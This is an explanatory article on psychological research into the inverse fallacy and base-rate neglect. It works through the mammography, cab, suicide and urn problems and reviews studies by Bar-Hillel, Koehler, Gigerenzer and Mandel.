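# The inverse fallacy: psychological research on why people confuse two conditional probabilities

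## What is the inverse fallacy, and how does it differ from ignoring base rates?

The inverse fallacy, also called transposing the conditional, is mistaking the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true for the probability that the hypothesis is true given the evidence. Suppose a screening test picks up 80% of cancers. A doctor commits the fallacy by concluding that a patient who tests positive has an 80% chance of cancer. For a rare cancer, the right figure may be below 10%.

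Psychologists have mostly studied the inverse fallacy through short word problems about medical tests and eyewitnesses. For a long time they thought people got these problems wrong because they ignored the base rate, which is how often the hypothesis is true in the relevant population, before anyone examines the case at hand. Ignoring base rates is also an error, and in one of the most famous problems it leads to the same number as the inverse fallacy. Telling the two apart takes a little probability theory.

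### The two directions of a conditional probability

A conditional probability, written P(A|B), is the probability of A given that B is the case. P(B|A) is a different quantity. *How to Confuse with Statistics* (Krämer and Gigerenzer, 2005) uses the example of the Pope. The probability that someone is human, given that they are the Pope, is 1, while the probability that someone is the Pope, given that they are human, was about 1 in 6 billion at the time. Nobody confuses those two, but people do confuse less absurd pairs. The paper also retells the case of a newspaper that learned of four times as many highway deaths at 7 p.m. as at 7 a.m. and inferred that evening driving was more dangerous. The count bears on P(7 p.m.|accident), but the danger to a driver is P(accident|7 p.m.), which depends on how many cars are on the road at that hour.

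Research on judgment uses H for the hypothesis and D for the data. P(H) is the base rate. P(D|H) is the hit rate, or how often the data appear when the hypothesis is true, and P(D|not-H) is the false-positive rate, or how often they appear when it is false. People have to estimate P(H|D), the posterior probability.

The two directions are linked because there are two ways to work out how often H and D occur together: P(H) × P(D|H), or P(D) × P(H|D). Setting these equal and rearranging gives the short form of Bayes' theorem:

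P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Unless H and D never occur together, P(H|D) equals P(D|H) only when the hypothesis and the evidence are equally common. Dawes, Mirels, Gold and colleagues (1993), in *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, found that people broke this rule even when they supplied the base rates themselves and were trying to judge personality accurately rather than solve a hypothetical puzzle. Participants equated the two conditional probabilities without equating the two unconditional ones, which is arithmetically impossible.

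### The mammography problem

The fuller version of Bayes' theorem spells out P(D). In words: take the cases in which the hypothesis is true and the evidence appears, and divide them by all the cases in which the evidence appears, whether the hypothesis is true or false. In symbols:

P(H|D) = [P(H) × P(D|H)] / [P(H) × P(D|H) + P(not-H) × P(D|not-H)]

The standard exercise is the mammography problem, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, adapted from David Eddy's work on how doctors reason. A forty-year-old woman has a positive mammogram during routine screening for breast cancer. The base rate of breast cancer in her group is 1%, and the mammogram has a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. The task is to estimate the probability that she has cancer.

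The top of the fraction is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The bottom adds 0.99 × 0.096, or about 0.095, for the healthy women who test positive, which brings it to 0.103. Dividing 0.008 by 0.103 gives 7.8%. Counts make the result easier to see. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. About 95 of the 990 without cancer also test positive, so 8 of the 103 positive results are cancers.

(The figure holds for a woman about whom nothing else is known. As Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, points out, a real patient with several risk factors would underestimate the danger if she started from the 1% for her age group.)

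Someone who neglects the base rate weighs the hit rate against the false-positive rate but treats cancer and no cancer as equally common. P(H) and P(not-H) then cancel out of the formula, leaving 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.096), or about 89%. That answer would be right if 500 of the 1,000 women had cancer, since there would then be 400 true positives and 48 false ones.

Someone who commits the inverse fallacy answers 80%. There is no calculation to do, since the hit rate is printed in the problem.

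Both people leave out the base rate, which is why the two errors are so easy to confuse. But the person who commits the inverse fallacy also leaves out the false-positive rate. If the mammogram were much worse, with a false-positive rate of 40%, the person who neglects only the base rate would lower their answer from 89% to 67%, while the person who commits the inverse fallacy would still say 80%. With the original test, if half the women had cancer, neglecting the base rate would do no harm because 89% would be correct, but 80% would still be wrong. Mandel and a colleague, Gaëlle Villejoubert, based an experiment published in 2002 on that last case.

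*Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982) examined how physicians use mammogram results when deciding whether to perform a biopsy, and concluded that many make major errors. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram between 70% and 80%, roughly ten times too high. Mandel argues that the inverse fallacy fits these answers better than base-rate neglect does, since the inverse fallacy predicts an answer of 80% and base-rate neglect predicts 89%.

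That seems right, though the evidence is thin. Gigerenzer, in *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, calls Eddy's study informal and gives the typical answer as around 75%, which is not quite the hit rate either. Another shortcut also gives a similar answer. Some people subtract the false-positive rate from the hit rate, a strategy Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call likelihood subtraction, which yields 70.4% here. This strategy ignores the base rate, but it is neither the inverse fallacy nor the calculation that leads to 89%.

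A problem with different numbers makes the possible errors easier to tell apart. Krämer and Gigerenzer describe a study of German doctors, with 14 years of experience on average, who had to interpret a positive result on a test for colorectal cancer. The base rate was 0.3%, the hit rate 50% and the false-positive rate 3%. The correct answer is about 5%. Someone who ignored the base rate would answer 94% (0.50 / 0.53). About half of the doctors answered either 50%, the hit rate, or 47%, the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. The other answers ranged from 1% to 99%, so no single error can account for the whole group.

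Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had already looked at the reasoning behind such numbers. Sixty students at the University of Salzburg wrote down their working on 15 problems, and the researchers credited a student with a strategy only if both the answer and the working matched it. When the problems supplied the same three probabilities as the mammography problem, the students gave 433 answers:

| Strategy | Answers |
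|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 69 |
| Hit rate alone | 67 |
| Hit rate, shifted by five points or fewer | 32 |
| Hit rate minus false-positive rate | 30 |

Most of the remaining answers came from other strategies or from working that the researchers could not classify. Their list leaves out only strategies that made up less than 1% of solutions, and the calculation that gives 89% in the mammography problem is not on it. This counts against base-rate neglect in its strict form. However, the researchers could not identify the strategy behind 119 of the 433 answers, and someone who neglects base rates intuitively would leave no calculation to find.

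There is also some evidence that doctors use base rates when they have no hit rate to copy. *Physician and nonphysician estimates of positive predictive value* compared estimates of the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram in two settings, diagnosis and the mass screening of women without symptoms, where cancer is much rarer. The study gave respondents no accuracy figures for the test. Eighty-eight percent of the general practitioners correctly rated cancer as more probable in the diagnostic setting, against 46% of a comparison group of MBAs. But the doctors underestimated the difference, giving estimates that were 27 percentage points apart on average when the true gap was at least 55.

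### The cab problem

The other famous exercise is much less helpful for telling the errors apart. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) opens with it. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel took it from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the founders of modern research on errors of judgment. In a city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that the witness names each color correctly 80% of the time and confuses it with the other color 20% of the time. What is the chance that the cab was Green?

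Out of 100 cabs, 15 are Green, and the witness would call 12 of them Green. The other 85 are Blue, and the witness would call 17 of those Green by mistake. That makes 29 reports of "Green", of which 12 are right, so the probability that a cab is Green when the witness calls it Green is 12/29, or 41%.

The most common answer to the cab problem is 80%, which both errors produce. The inverse fallacy gives 80% because that is the hit rate. Base-rate neglect means dividing the hit rate by the sum of the hit rate and the false-positive rate, which gives 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20), also 80%. The division changes nothing whenever the two rates sum to 1, and they must do so here because the witness is equally accurate with both colors. A person who answers 80% has therefore not used the base rate, but we cannot tell from the answer which mistake they made.

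Bar-Hillel describes a line of thought that makes 80% very tempting: the witness is right about colors 80% of the time, so this particular report has an 80% chance of being right. The flaw is that 80% is an average over reports of "Blue" and reports of "Green". If the witness saw all 100 cabs, 71 would be reported as "Blue", 68 of them correctly, and 29 as "Green", 12 of them correctly. That is 80 correct reports in total, but a report of "Blue" is right about 96% of the time, while a report of "Green", which is what the court heard, is right only about 41% of the time.

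Bar-Hillel defined the base-rate fallacy as letting evidence about the particular case dominate the base rate. An answer of 80% fits this broad definition however the person reached it, so researchers had little reason to investigate the reasoning behind it. Problems that cannot distinguish the inverse fallacy from ignoring the base rate have stayed in use. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, a 2015 review of research on Bayesian reasoning, illustrates the standard task with a prenatal test for Down's syndrome that has a base rate of 5%, a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The correct answer is about 17%, but both errors lead to 80%.

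### An early warning and four names

Clinical psychologists were warned of the error well before the laboratory experiments. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), Meehl and Rosen argued that a diagnostic test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would, and they complained that published studies virtually never reported base rates. According to Dawes and colleagues, the two had also noticed colleagues treating the probability of a sign given a diagnosis as if it were the probability of the diagnosis given the sign, an error that got the name "inverse fallacy" four decades later. Bar-Hillel cited the same paper in 1977 for a lesson about base rates, that clinicians should trust a test less when it returns a rare verdict, such as "suicidal", than when it returns a common one.

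Researchers gave the error several names in the mid-1990s. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, lists four: the Fisherian algorithm (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage), the confusion hypothesis (Laura Macchi), the conversion error (Christopher Wolfe), and the inverse fallacy (Jonathan Koehler, in a review published in 1996). Macchi (1995), in *Pragmatic Aspects of the Base-Rate Fallacy*, looked for the source of the confusion in the wording of the problems.

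The label "Fisherian" refers to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who promoted significance testing, in which a researcher works out how probable the data would be if there were no real effect. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage chose the label with some reluctance, because relying on P(D|H) alone, as Fisher did, is not the same as mistaking it for P(H|D). They had in mind the common misreading of Fisher's method, in which a significance level of 1% is taken to mean a 1% probability that there is no effect. Krämer and Gigerenzer report a survey in which a third of statistics instructors, a third of academic psychologists and 59% of statistics students believed that a significant result let them deduce the probability of the experimental hypothesis.

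The same misreading nearly led to a man's conviction for murder in the German city of Wuppertal in 1973, and he escaped only because he had a perfect alibi. A forensic expert correctly calculated a 2.7% probability that the blood groups would match by chance, but then concluded that the defendant was 97.3% likely to be guilty. Evidence from textile fibers later raised that figure to nearly 100%.

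Researchers still don't use the two terms consistently. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* (2020) describes the base-rate fallacy as a reverse inference from P(D|H) that ignores the prior probability, which treats the two errors as one. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, a 2022 study of computer-aided detection, treats them as separate explanations and finds that neither fully accounts for the radiologists' mistakes. A statistical model of their answers that included the base rate differed significantly from one that left it out, so the radiologists had not ignored it altogether.

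## What did Bar-Hillel's experiments and Koehler's review establish?

In the 1970s psychologists agreed that people often ignore base rates, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman and Tversky had given people short personality sketches and asked which group each person described probably belonged to. People's answers depended on the sketches and hardly at all on the sizes of the groups. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by representativeness, meaning how closely a description resembles a typical member of a group, which doesn't depend on the group's size. Richard Nisbett and colleagues argued instead that people neglect base rates because they are abstract and have less influence than a vivid individual case.

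Bar-Hillel considered both explanations too narrow, because people also ignore the base rate in the cab problem, which has no personality description to compare with a stereotype. To look for a better explanation, Bar-Hillel gave about 45 word problems to some 1,500 people. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who solved the problems during their entrance exams, so they had good reason to try hard. Participants usually got one problem and about four minutes to solve it.

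### Cabs and suicides

Fifty-two people answered the cab problem in its standard form, for which the correct answer is 41%. Thirty-six percent of them said 80%, which was also the median answer, and only about one in ten came close to 41%. Other researchers had already given the problem to another 95 people, and across all 147 the median and the most common answer were both 80%.

Bar-Hillel and others changed the problem in many ways. They put the witness's accuracy before the base rate, swapped the colors, had the witness name the larger company, asked for the chance that the witness was wrong, and replaced the numbers with phrases such as "most of the cabs in the city are Blue". The typical answer still depended only on the witness's accuracy. These changes could not show whether people were inverting the conditional or neglecting the base rate, since both errors still led to the same answer.

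Bar-Hillel saw part of this difficulty. People might be falling for the tempting argument from the witness's average accuracy, and that mistake might not be the base-rate fallacy. The suicide problem could test this because it has no witness. It concerns adults aged 25 to 35, of whom 80% are married and 20% are single. The percentage of suicides is three times as large among single people as among married people. Participants had to estimate how many of 100 suicides in this age group were single.

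Because the rate is three times as high among single people, 20 of them count as much as 60 married people, so the correct answer is 60 out of 140, or 43%. Of the 37 people who tried the problem, 16 answered 75%, which would be right if the two groups were the same size. Only six gave answers between 30% and 50%.

People can't get 75% here by copying a hit rate, because the problem doesn't give one. It gives a ratio of three to one, which they must have converted to three quarters themselves. Bar-Hillel showed this more clearly in a variant with invented rates, in which suicide caused 15% of deaths among single people and 5% among married people. Someone who committed the inverse fallacy would answer 15%. The most common answer was 75%, which is what someone would get by neglecting the base rate and dividing 15 by the sum of 15 and 5.

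This is base-rate neglect without any inversion, and it is the best evidence in the study that the two errors are separate. But Bar-Hillel gives no separate count for that variant. The study had 14 variants and about 600 participants. The most common answer was always 75%, except when Bar-Hillel raised the ratio to nine to one and it became 90%, as base-rate neglect predicts. The share of people who gave the most common answer ranged from 25% to 80% across the variants.

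People may have misread the problem, since 75% would be correct if the *number* of suicides were three times as large among single people. Bar-Hillel replied that people gave much the same answers when the problem stated the two percentages, which makes that misreading less likely. A more serious limit is that the original suicide problem contained no hit rate to copy, so people had no opportunity to commit the inverse fallacy. Their neglect of the base rate there doesn't show that they also neglect it in the cab problem.

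### Ten urns

Another of Bar-Hillel's problems suggests that neglect of base rates is not the whole story, although Bar-Hillel did not use it to make that point. Ten urns contain red and blue beads. In a Blue urn 75% of the beads are blue, and in a Red urn 75% are red. Someone picks an urn at random and draws four beads from it. How probable is it that the urn is a Blue one? Bar-Hillel varied the number of Blue urns and the beads drawn:

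| Urns | Beads drawn | Correct answer | Answer if the base rate is ignored | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Blue, 2 Red | 3 blue, 1 red | 97% | 90% | 75% (14 of 54 people) |
| 5 Blue, 5 Red | 3 blue, 1 red | 90% | 90% | 75% (20 of 50) |
| 8 Blue, 2 Red | 1 blue, 3 red | 31% | 10% | 25% (13 of 53) |
| 5 Blue, 5 Red | 1 blue, 3 red | 10% | 10% | 25% (6 of 20) |

Bar-Hillel pointed out that the most common answer was the same whether there were eight Blue urns or five. This looks like base-rate neglect, but with five urns of each kind, someone who only neglected the base rate would still have correctly answered 90%.

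So these people were making another mistake, either as well or instead. They may have taken the share of blue beads in a Blue urn, which is the hit rate for a single bead, as the chance that the urn was Blue. That would be close to the inverse fallacy, although the hit rate for the whole sample of three blue beads and one red is only 42%. Or they may have answered 75% because three quarters of the beads in their sample were blue. Bar-Hillel preferred this second kind of explanation, in which people judge by how well the sample resembles the urn.

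### Relevance

Bar-Hillel's main thesis was that people ignore base rates because they think they should. They rank the information in a problem by how relevant it seems, and let the more relevant item dominate. They combine two items only when both seem equally relevant. This crude ranking happens before people weigh any numbers, so worthless evidence can outrank very informative evidence. People readily use a base rate when it is the only information available.

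Bar-Hillel suggested that information seems more relevant when it concerns the particular case, as the witness's testimony concerns the cab in the accident, or when it has a causal connection to the outcome. Single life could plausibly drive people to suicide, whereas the fact that most young adults are married looks like a mere statistic. In the published article of 1980, Bar-Hillel combined the two ideas, proposing that a causal statistic seems relevant because people can read it as information about the individual members of a group.

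If this is right, people should be able to combine two items that look alike, and they do, though not correctly. In one version of the cab problem there are two witnesses. The first is right 80% of the time and says the cab was Green, while the second is right 70% of the time and says it was Blue. Of 27 people, 14 put the chance of Green at 55%, and all but one of the rest were within five points of that. The first witness's report alone suggests an 80% chance of Green and the second's suggests 30%, and the average of the two is 55%. The correct answer is 23%. Someone who ignored the base rate but otherwise followed Bayes' theorem would say 63%, so these people were averaging.

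When both witnesses said Green, 24 of 29 people answered 75%. That is lower than the 80% people typically give after hearing one witness, although a second witness who agrees should raise their estimate.

The dream problem shows that people can base a probability judgment on an irrelevant number. In the problem, 80% of adults say that they dream and 20% say that they don't, and in close to 70% of married couples both spouses belong to the same category. Participants estimated the chance that the husband of Mrs. X, a Nondreamer, is also a Nondreamer. The median and most common answer was 70%, but the correct answer is 20%. If people married at random, 64% of couples would be two Dreamers and 4% two Nondreamers, so 68% would match, which is about the figure given. Mrs. X's category therefore has no bearing on her husband's.

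People seem to have read the 70% as a tendency to marry someone similar, and so thought it was more relevant to a husband than a figure about adults in general was. Although this isn't the inverse fallacy, it resembles the mistake about the witness in that people relied on an average over all couples that is badly wrong for couples in which the wife is a Nondreamer.

Bar-Hillel then tried to get people to use the base rate by putting the cab problem's numbers into new stories. In the motor problem, a pumping station has two motors of the same model and age, but motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns and motor B only 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right about four times in five points to motor B. The base rate now sounds like a fact about a particular motor, because it suggests that A is in worse shape. The median estimate from 39 people of the probability that B caused the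 breakdown was 40%, close to the correct 41%.

The intercom problem instead makes the evidence look as incidental as the base rate. A pedestrian did not see the cab's color but heard an intercom through its window. Intercoms are in 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones. The correct answer is again 41%, and the median answer was 48%.

These medians make people look better at the task than they were, because the answers to both problems were widely scattered and a median near 41% does not mean that many people worked out 41%. The two problems were among seven that Bar-Hillel wrote around the same numbers, five in the style of the motor problem and two in the style of the intercom problem. The medians for the seven ranged from 38% to 75%, and 80% was still the most common answer in three of the five motor-style versions.

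That spread is a problem for the relevance account, because the account gives no way to predict which stories will make a base rate seem relevant. Bar-Hillel admitted having no systematic theory of relevance and never asked participants to rate it. The most direct evidence for the account came from an earlier study by Don Lyon and Paul Slovic, who let people choose among reasoned arguments about the cab problem. The correct argument was that both the base rate and the witness mattered, but half the participants chose the argument that only the witness did.

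The intercom result has another possible explanation. Anyone who copied the hit rate would still have answered 80%, so fewer people must have copied it than in the cab problem. Perhaps, as Bar-Hillel thought, the base rate had become relatively more important. But "80% of Green cabs have intercoms" may also be harder to invert than a statement about how often a witness is right. Nobody is likely to think it means that 80% of the cabs with intercoms are Green, whereas "the witness is right 80% of the time" sounds very much like a statement about this particular report. The experiment changed both the relative importance of the base rate and the ease of inversion, so we can't tell from its result which explanation is correct.

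### Koehler's review

By the mid-1990s many psychologists thought it was settled that people ignore base rates. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, wrote that the field had been "oversold" on this idea and criticized it on three grounds.

Koehler first reexamined the experiments, including Kahneman and Tversky's problem in which a personality sketch describes someone from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. He concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree. Base rates have more influence when people learn them from experience, when people can think of them as frequencies, and when they are reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual case.

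Bar-Hillel's results fit Koehler's conclusion better than the claim that people ignore base rates. Nearly two thirds of the people who answered the cab problem gave an answer other than 80%, and most answers to the motor problem lay between the base rate and the hit rate. But Koehler's "almost always" is hard to reconcile with the suicide problem, where the most common answer always left out the base rate, even in the variants where Bar-Hillel changed it.

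Koehler's second criticism concerned the use of Bayes' theorem as the standard of correct reasoning. The theorem is not in doubt, but a researcher who uses it to call someone's answer wrong must assume that the numbers in the problem are the right ones to put into it and that the person understood the task as the researcher did. Koehler complained that researchers often left such assumptions unchecked and made no attempt to find out what people were trying to achieve.

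Bar-Hillel had raised a similar difficulty in 1977. If you know the proportion of Blue cabs in the part of town where the accident happened, you should use it instead of the figure for the whole city. But if the local figure is only a rough estimate, the city-wide figure is still relevant, and it is not obvious how much weight to give each.

The third complaint was about method. Word problems supply a single exact base rate, while base rates in real life are ambiguous, unreliable and liable to change. Sometimes other clues already carry the same information, so a person can ignore the base rate and lose nothing. Koehler wanted psychologists to study decisions in realistic settings and develop advice that would help people make them.

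None of these three arguments is about the inverse fallacy, but Koehler gave the error its present name. Mandel counts him, with Eddy and Robert Hamm, among the researchers who gave reasons to think that inversion could explain errors that others had put down to neglected base rates. In the title of a chapter that Koehler cites, Martin Braine and colleagues ask whether the base-rate fallacy is an instance of "asserting the consequent". In that error, the logical counterpart of the inverse fallacy, a person concludes H from "if H, then D" and the fact of D.

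This suggestion is in some tension with the rest of Koehler's case. Someone who copies the hit rate gives the base rate no weight. If people almost always give it some weight, then neither pure inversion nor pure neglect can be the usual error. A weaker version could still be true, in which people start from the hit rate and then adjust it, as some of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students did by a few points.

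### Objections and reply

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Koehler's article with commentaries from other researchers, few of whom defended the claim that people simply ignore base rates. Keren and Thijs thought the dispute was about whether the glass was half full or half empty, which was a reasonable reading of the evidence on whether people use base rates. For example, someone who answers 60% to the cab problem has moved about halfway from 80% to the correct 41%. Koehler could count this as using the base rate, and Bar-Hillel could count it as failing to use it properly, even if they agreed on the facts.

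Thomsen and Borgida (1996), in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?*, called Koehler's critique persuasive but thought it went too far. They wanted to keep laboratory experiments and to keep Bayes' theorem as a standard. Margolis (1996), in *Nuancing should not imply neglecting*, warned against treating the errors as "explained away" just because their interpretation had become more complicated. This seems fair, since a doctor who answers 80% to the mammography problem is wrong about the patient's risk even if doctors use base rates sensibly elsewhere.

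Other commentators went further than Koehler in criticizing the traditional research. Connolly (1996), in *Are base rates a natural category of information?*, argued that the fallacy depends on experiments in which every piece of information is clearly either a base rate or evidence about the individual. Outside the laboratory it may be impossible to tell which is which, and then the fallacy has no clear meaning. The distinction is already unclear in the suicide problem, where both numbers are statistics about a population.

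In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, Gigerenzer gave a personal example of the trouble with choosing a base rate. Gigerenzer had to take an HIV test to apply for an American green card, and on the way to the test tried to work out what a positive result would mean. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, the test detected 99% of infections, and it gave a false positive for 0.5% of uninfected men. Out of 10,000 men, 2 would have the virus and test positive, and about 50 would test positive without having it, so a positive result would mean a 4% chance of infection.

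But Gigerenzer, like everyone, belonged to many groups, and each may have a different base rate. If 2% of people in a group had the virus, a member with the same positive result would have about an 80% chance of having it. Bayes' theorem doesn't specify which group to use. Gigerenzer also accused researchers of a double standard, since they used Fisher's significance tests, which ignore base rates, to decide whether other people reasoned in a Bayesian way.

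This difficulty doesn't excuse the inverse fallacy, because someone who answers 99% after a positive HIV test hasn't chosen a reference group at all. Uncertainty about the base rate justifies giving a range of answers, but the hit rate may fall outside that range.

Replying to commentators in *Issues for the next generation of base rate research*, Koehler (1996) reported wide agreement that simple conclusions about a general base-rate fallacy were inappropriate, and that it would be more useful to find out when people give base rates more or less weight. Most commentators also welcomed more realistic research, though those interested only in mental processes thought it less important. For example, McLeod and Watt (1996), in *How are base rates used?*, accepted that people use base rates to varying degrees but insisted that only tightly controlled experiments could show how. Koehler still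 held that the best studies would judge people by how well they perform in the real world.

Real decisions, though, are a poor place to study whether people's reasoning inverts a conditional probability or neglects a base rate. A doctor seldom knows the exact base rate or hit rate. A researcher can set these rates in a word problem so that the two errors lead to different answers, but cannot do so when watching a doctor at work.

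## What did Villejoubert and Mandel test, and has their account held up?

In *The inverse fallacy*, Villejoubert and Mandel (2002) gave 45 people a series of probability problems, each with two hypotheses. They gave the two hypotheses equal base rates in every problem so that neglecting the base rates would not cause errors. Any errors people made therefore needed another cause.

They also asked for both the probability that the hypothesis is true given the evidence, P(H|D), and the probability that it is false given the same evidence, P(not-H|D), whereas most studies ask for only one. The two probabilities must sum to 1, a rule psychologists call additivity. People who commit the inverse fallacy usually break this rule.

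### Why inverse answers don't add up

Suppose a town is split evenly between Group A and Group B, and 80% of Group A and 60% of Group B own a bicycle. You meet someone who owns one. If each group has 100 members, 80 of the 140 bicycle owners are in Group A, so the probability that this person is in Group A is 57% and the probability that they are in Group B is 43%. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy answers 80% and 60%, which sum to 140%.

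Now suppose bicycles are rarer, and only 30% of Group A and 10% of Group B own one. Of the 40 owners, 30 are in Group A, so the correct answers are 75% and 25%. The inverse answers are 30% and 10%, which sum to only 40%.

When the base rates are equal, the inverse answer is always the correct answer multiplied by the sum of the two rates (57% × 1.4 = 80%, and 75% × 0.4 = 30%). So inversion makes people's estimates too high when the rates sum to more than 1 and too low when they sum to less. If they sum to 1, inversion gives the correct answer. For example, if the cab problem's city had equal numbers of Green and Blue cabs, the correct answer would be 80%, and nobody could tell who had reached it by inverting.

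Additivity also helps distinguish the inverse fallacy from base-rate neglect when the base rates are unequal, because people who only neglect base rates still give probabilities that add up to 100%. In the mammography problem, they would say 89% for cancer and 11% for no cancer. Someone who inverted both questions would say 80% and 9.6%, which add up to only about 90%.

Villejoubert and Mandel found the pattern that inversion predicts. According to Mandel, most participants departed from Bayes' theorem. On average, their paired judgments summed to more than 1 when the inverse probabilities did, and to less than 1 when the inverse probabilities did. The average error in their estimates also followed the inverse probabilities in direction and size.

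This is good evidence that inversion can cause errors without base-rate neglect. The findings about Bayes' theorem and additivity are not independent, though, because correct answers always sum to 1. If someone's two answers sum to 1.2, their errors must sum to 0.2. The experiment also doesn't show how often people invert when base rates are unequal, as they are in most of the famous problems.

An earlier study by Christopher Wolfe provides some evidence on this. Wolfe examined which information people seek when solving such problems. Mandel reports that they were much more interested in the hit rate than in the base rate or the false-positive rate, and that the more they concentrated on the hit rate, the less they attended to the base rate. Some apparent base-rate neglect may therefore be a by-product of inversion.

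### Intelligence analysts on a game show

Mandel gave an adapted version of the task to 43 trainee intelligence analysts at a Canadian military school. The analysts imagined being contestants on a game show who meet eight mystery people, each from Group A or Group B, with the population split evenly between the groups. For each person, they learned whether that person had some attribute, such as being a smoker, and how common the attribute was in each group. They then estimated the chance that the person was in Group A and the chance that the person was in Group B.

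Mandel took the numbers from the 2002 experiment. There were four combinations, each of which appeared twice:

| Probability of the observation in Group A | Probability in Group B | Correct answers | Sum of inverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 2% | 95% and 5% | 44% |
| 60% | 20% | 75% and 25% | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% and 33% | 120% |
| 98% | 58% | 63% and 37% | 156% |

The analysts' answers summed to 0.83 on average for problems where inverse answers sum to less than 1, and to 0.99 for problems where inverse answers sum to more than 1. The difference was in the predicted direction, but the predicted sums above 1 did not appear. Mandel acknowledged that the result supported the inverse fallacy less strongly than the earlier experiment had.

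The effect was also small. If all the analysts had inverted every probability, the two averages would have been 0.62 and 1.38, a gap of 0.76. The actual gap was 0.16, about a fifth of that. Inversion would also have put the analysts' totals much further from 1 when the inverse answers summed to 0.44 than when they summed to 0.80, but Mandel's analysis found no significant effect of this kind.

One detail of the design favors inversion over the simpler explanation that people copy the numbers they see. In half the problems, the attribute was absent. If 58% of Group A and 98% of Group B smoke and the mystery person doesn't, the inverse probabilities are 42% and 2%, and finding them requires subtraction. Copying the printed numbers would have given a sum of 156% rather than 44%, reversing the prediction. Whether the attribute was present or absent made no significant difference, so copying alone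 probably doesn't explain the result.

The additivity test may have missed some of the inversion. The two questions came one after the other, so an analyst could have answered 42% to the first by inverting and then subtracted from 100% to get 58% for the second. Those answers sum to 100%, although the correct ones are 95% and 5%. Mandel notes that asking the questions so close together makes people more likely to give answers that sum to 100%. Three analysts answered 50% to both questions on most problems, which probably meant they didn't know. Of the other 40, just over half gave answers that summed to 100% on all eight problems.

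The analysts also had to say which group they thought each person belonged to. Nearly half of them chose, at least once, the group they had just rated as less probable. Neither inversion nor base-rate neglect explains this, so some of the errors were probably due to confusion or carelessness.

After a short lesson on drawing the numbers as a tree of counts, the analysts' average rose to 0.95 on the problems where it had been 0.83. But the lesson also included the rule that the two probabilities must sum to 100%, so the improvement doesn't show that the analysts had stopped inverting conditional probabilities.

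### A shortfall that inversion can't explain

Across all eight problems, the analysts' answers summed to an average of 0.91 before the lesson. Inversion can't explain this, because the inverse answers in the table sum to exactly 1 on average. Mandel calculated a similar overall average, 0.916, from the published results of the 2002 experiment. People seem to give answers that sum to less than 1 for some other reason as well.

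An experiment with quite different materials shows the same thing. Williams and Mandel (2007), in *Do Evaluation Frames Improve the Quality of Conditional Probability Judgment?*, asked 40 University of Toronto students to imagine that they were military analysts investigating an outbreak of illness. Instead of percentages, the students saw the records of 20 patients, one every few seconds, each showing whether the patient had a certain virus and whether the patient had the illness. They then answered a question such as "When the virus is present, how likely is the illness to be present?" Each student did this 28 times with different sets of records.

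Half the students got questions that named the alternative by ending with "rather than absent." Their paired judgments summed to 96% on average, compared with 89% for the other half. The 96% average was still significantly below 100%.

In every set, each conditional probability equalled its inverse, so a student who inverted every question would still have given the correct answers, and the pairs would have summed to 100%. In one set, for example, 8 patients had both the virus and the illness, 2 had only the virus, 2 had only the illness and 8 had neither. Of the 10 patients with the virus, 8 were ill, and of the 10 patients who were ill, 8 had the virus, so both probabilities were 80%.

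Williams and Mandel were studying the wording of questions rather than inversion, and they found no complete explanation for the shortfall. The students overestimated probabilities of zero and underestimated those above 40%. When the correct answer to both questions was 50%, they underestimated both, so the two answers summed to less than 100%. Mandel later pointed out that the pattern was visible only because the questions covered the whole range of probabilities, which a single word problem can't do.

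The students also rated how important each kind of record was to each question. Those whose questions left out the alternative rated the records that supported it as less important. This difference statistically accounted for the effect of the wording, but the explanation is puzzling because people who discount evidence for the alternative should give estimates that are too high, and these students' estimates were too low.

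All the students gave too much weight to irrelevant records. When the question was about patients with the virus, for example, they thought patients without it mattered too. Some of this could have been inversion, since anyone who confuses the question with "How many of the ill patients have the virus?" will want to know about patients who were ill without it. The analysis combined the two kinds of irrelevant record, so we can't tell whether inversion contributed.

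People's sums often fall below 1 anyway, so a sum below 1 is weak evidence of inversion and a sum above 1 is stronger evidence. The 2002 experiment found sums above 1 where inversion predicted them, but the experiment with the analysts did not. The tendency towards low sums may depend on the method. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026) describes failures of paired judgments to sum to 1 as surprising, but not yet established as robust across different kinds of experiment.

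### Personality traits and mammograms

All the game-show problems gave people the inverse probabilities or numbers from which they could easily calculate them. People might invert less when they have to rely on their own knowledge. Participants had to do this in *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, by Dawes and colleagues.

The researchers checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another, so they didn't need to know the true figures. Suppose you think that 60% of talkative people are friendly and that 60% of friendly people are talkative. This implies that talkative and friendly people are equally common. If you also say that 70% of people are friendly and 40% are talkative, you contradict yourself, as the participants did.

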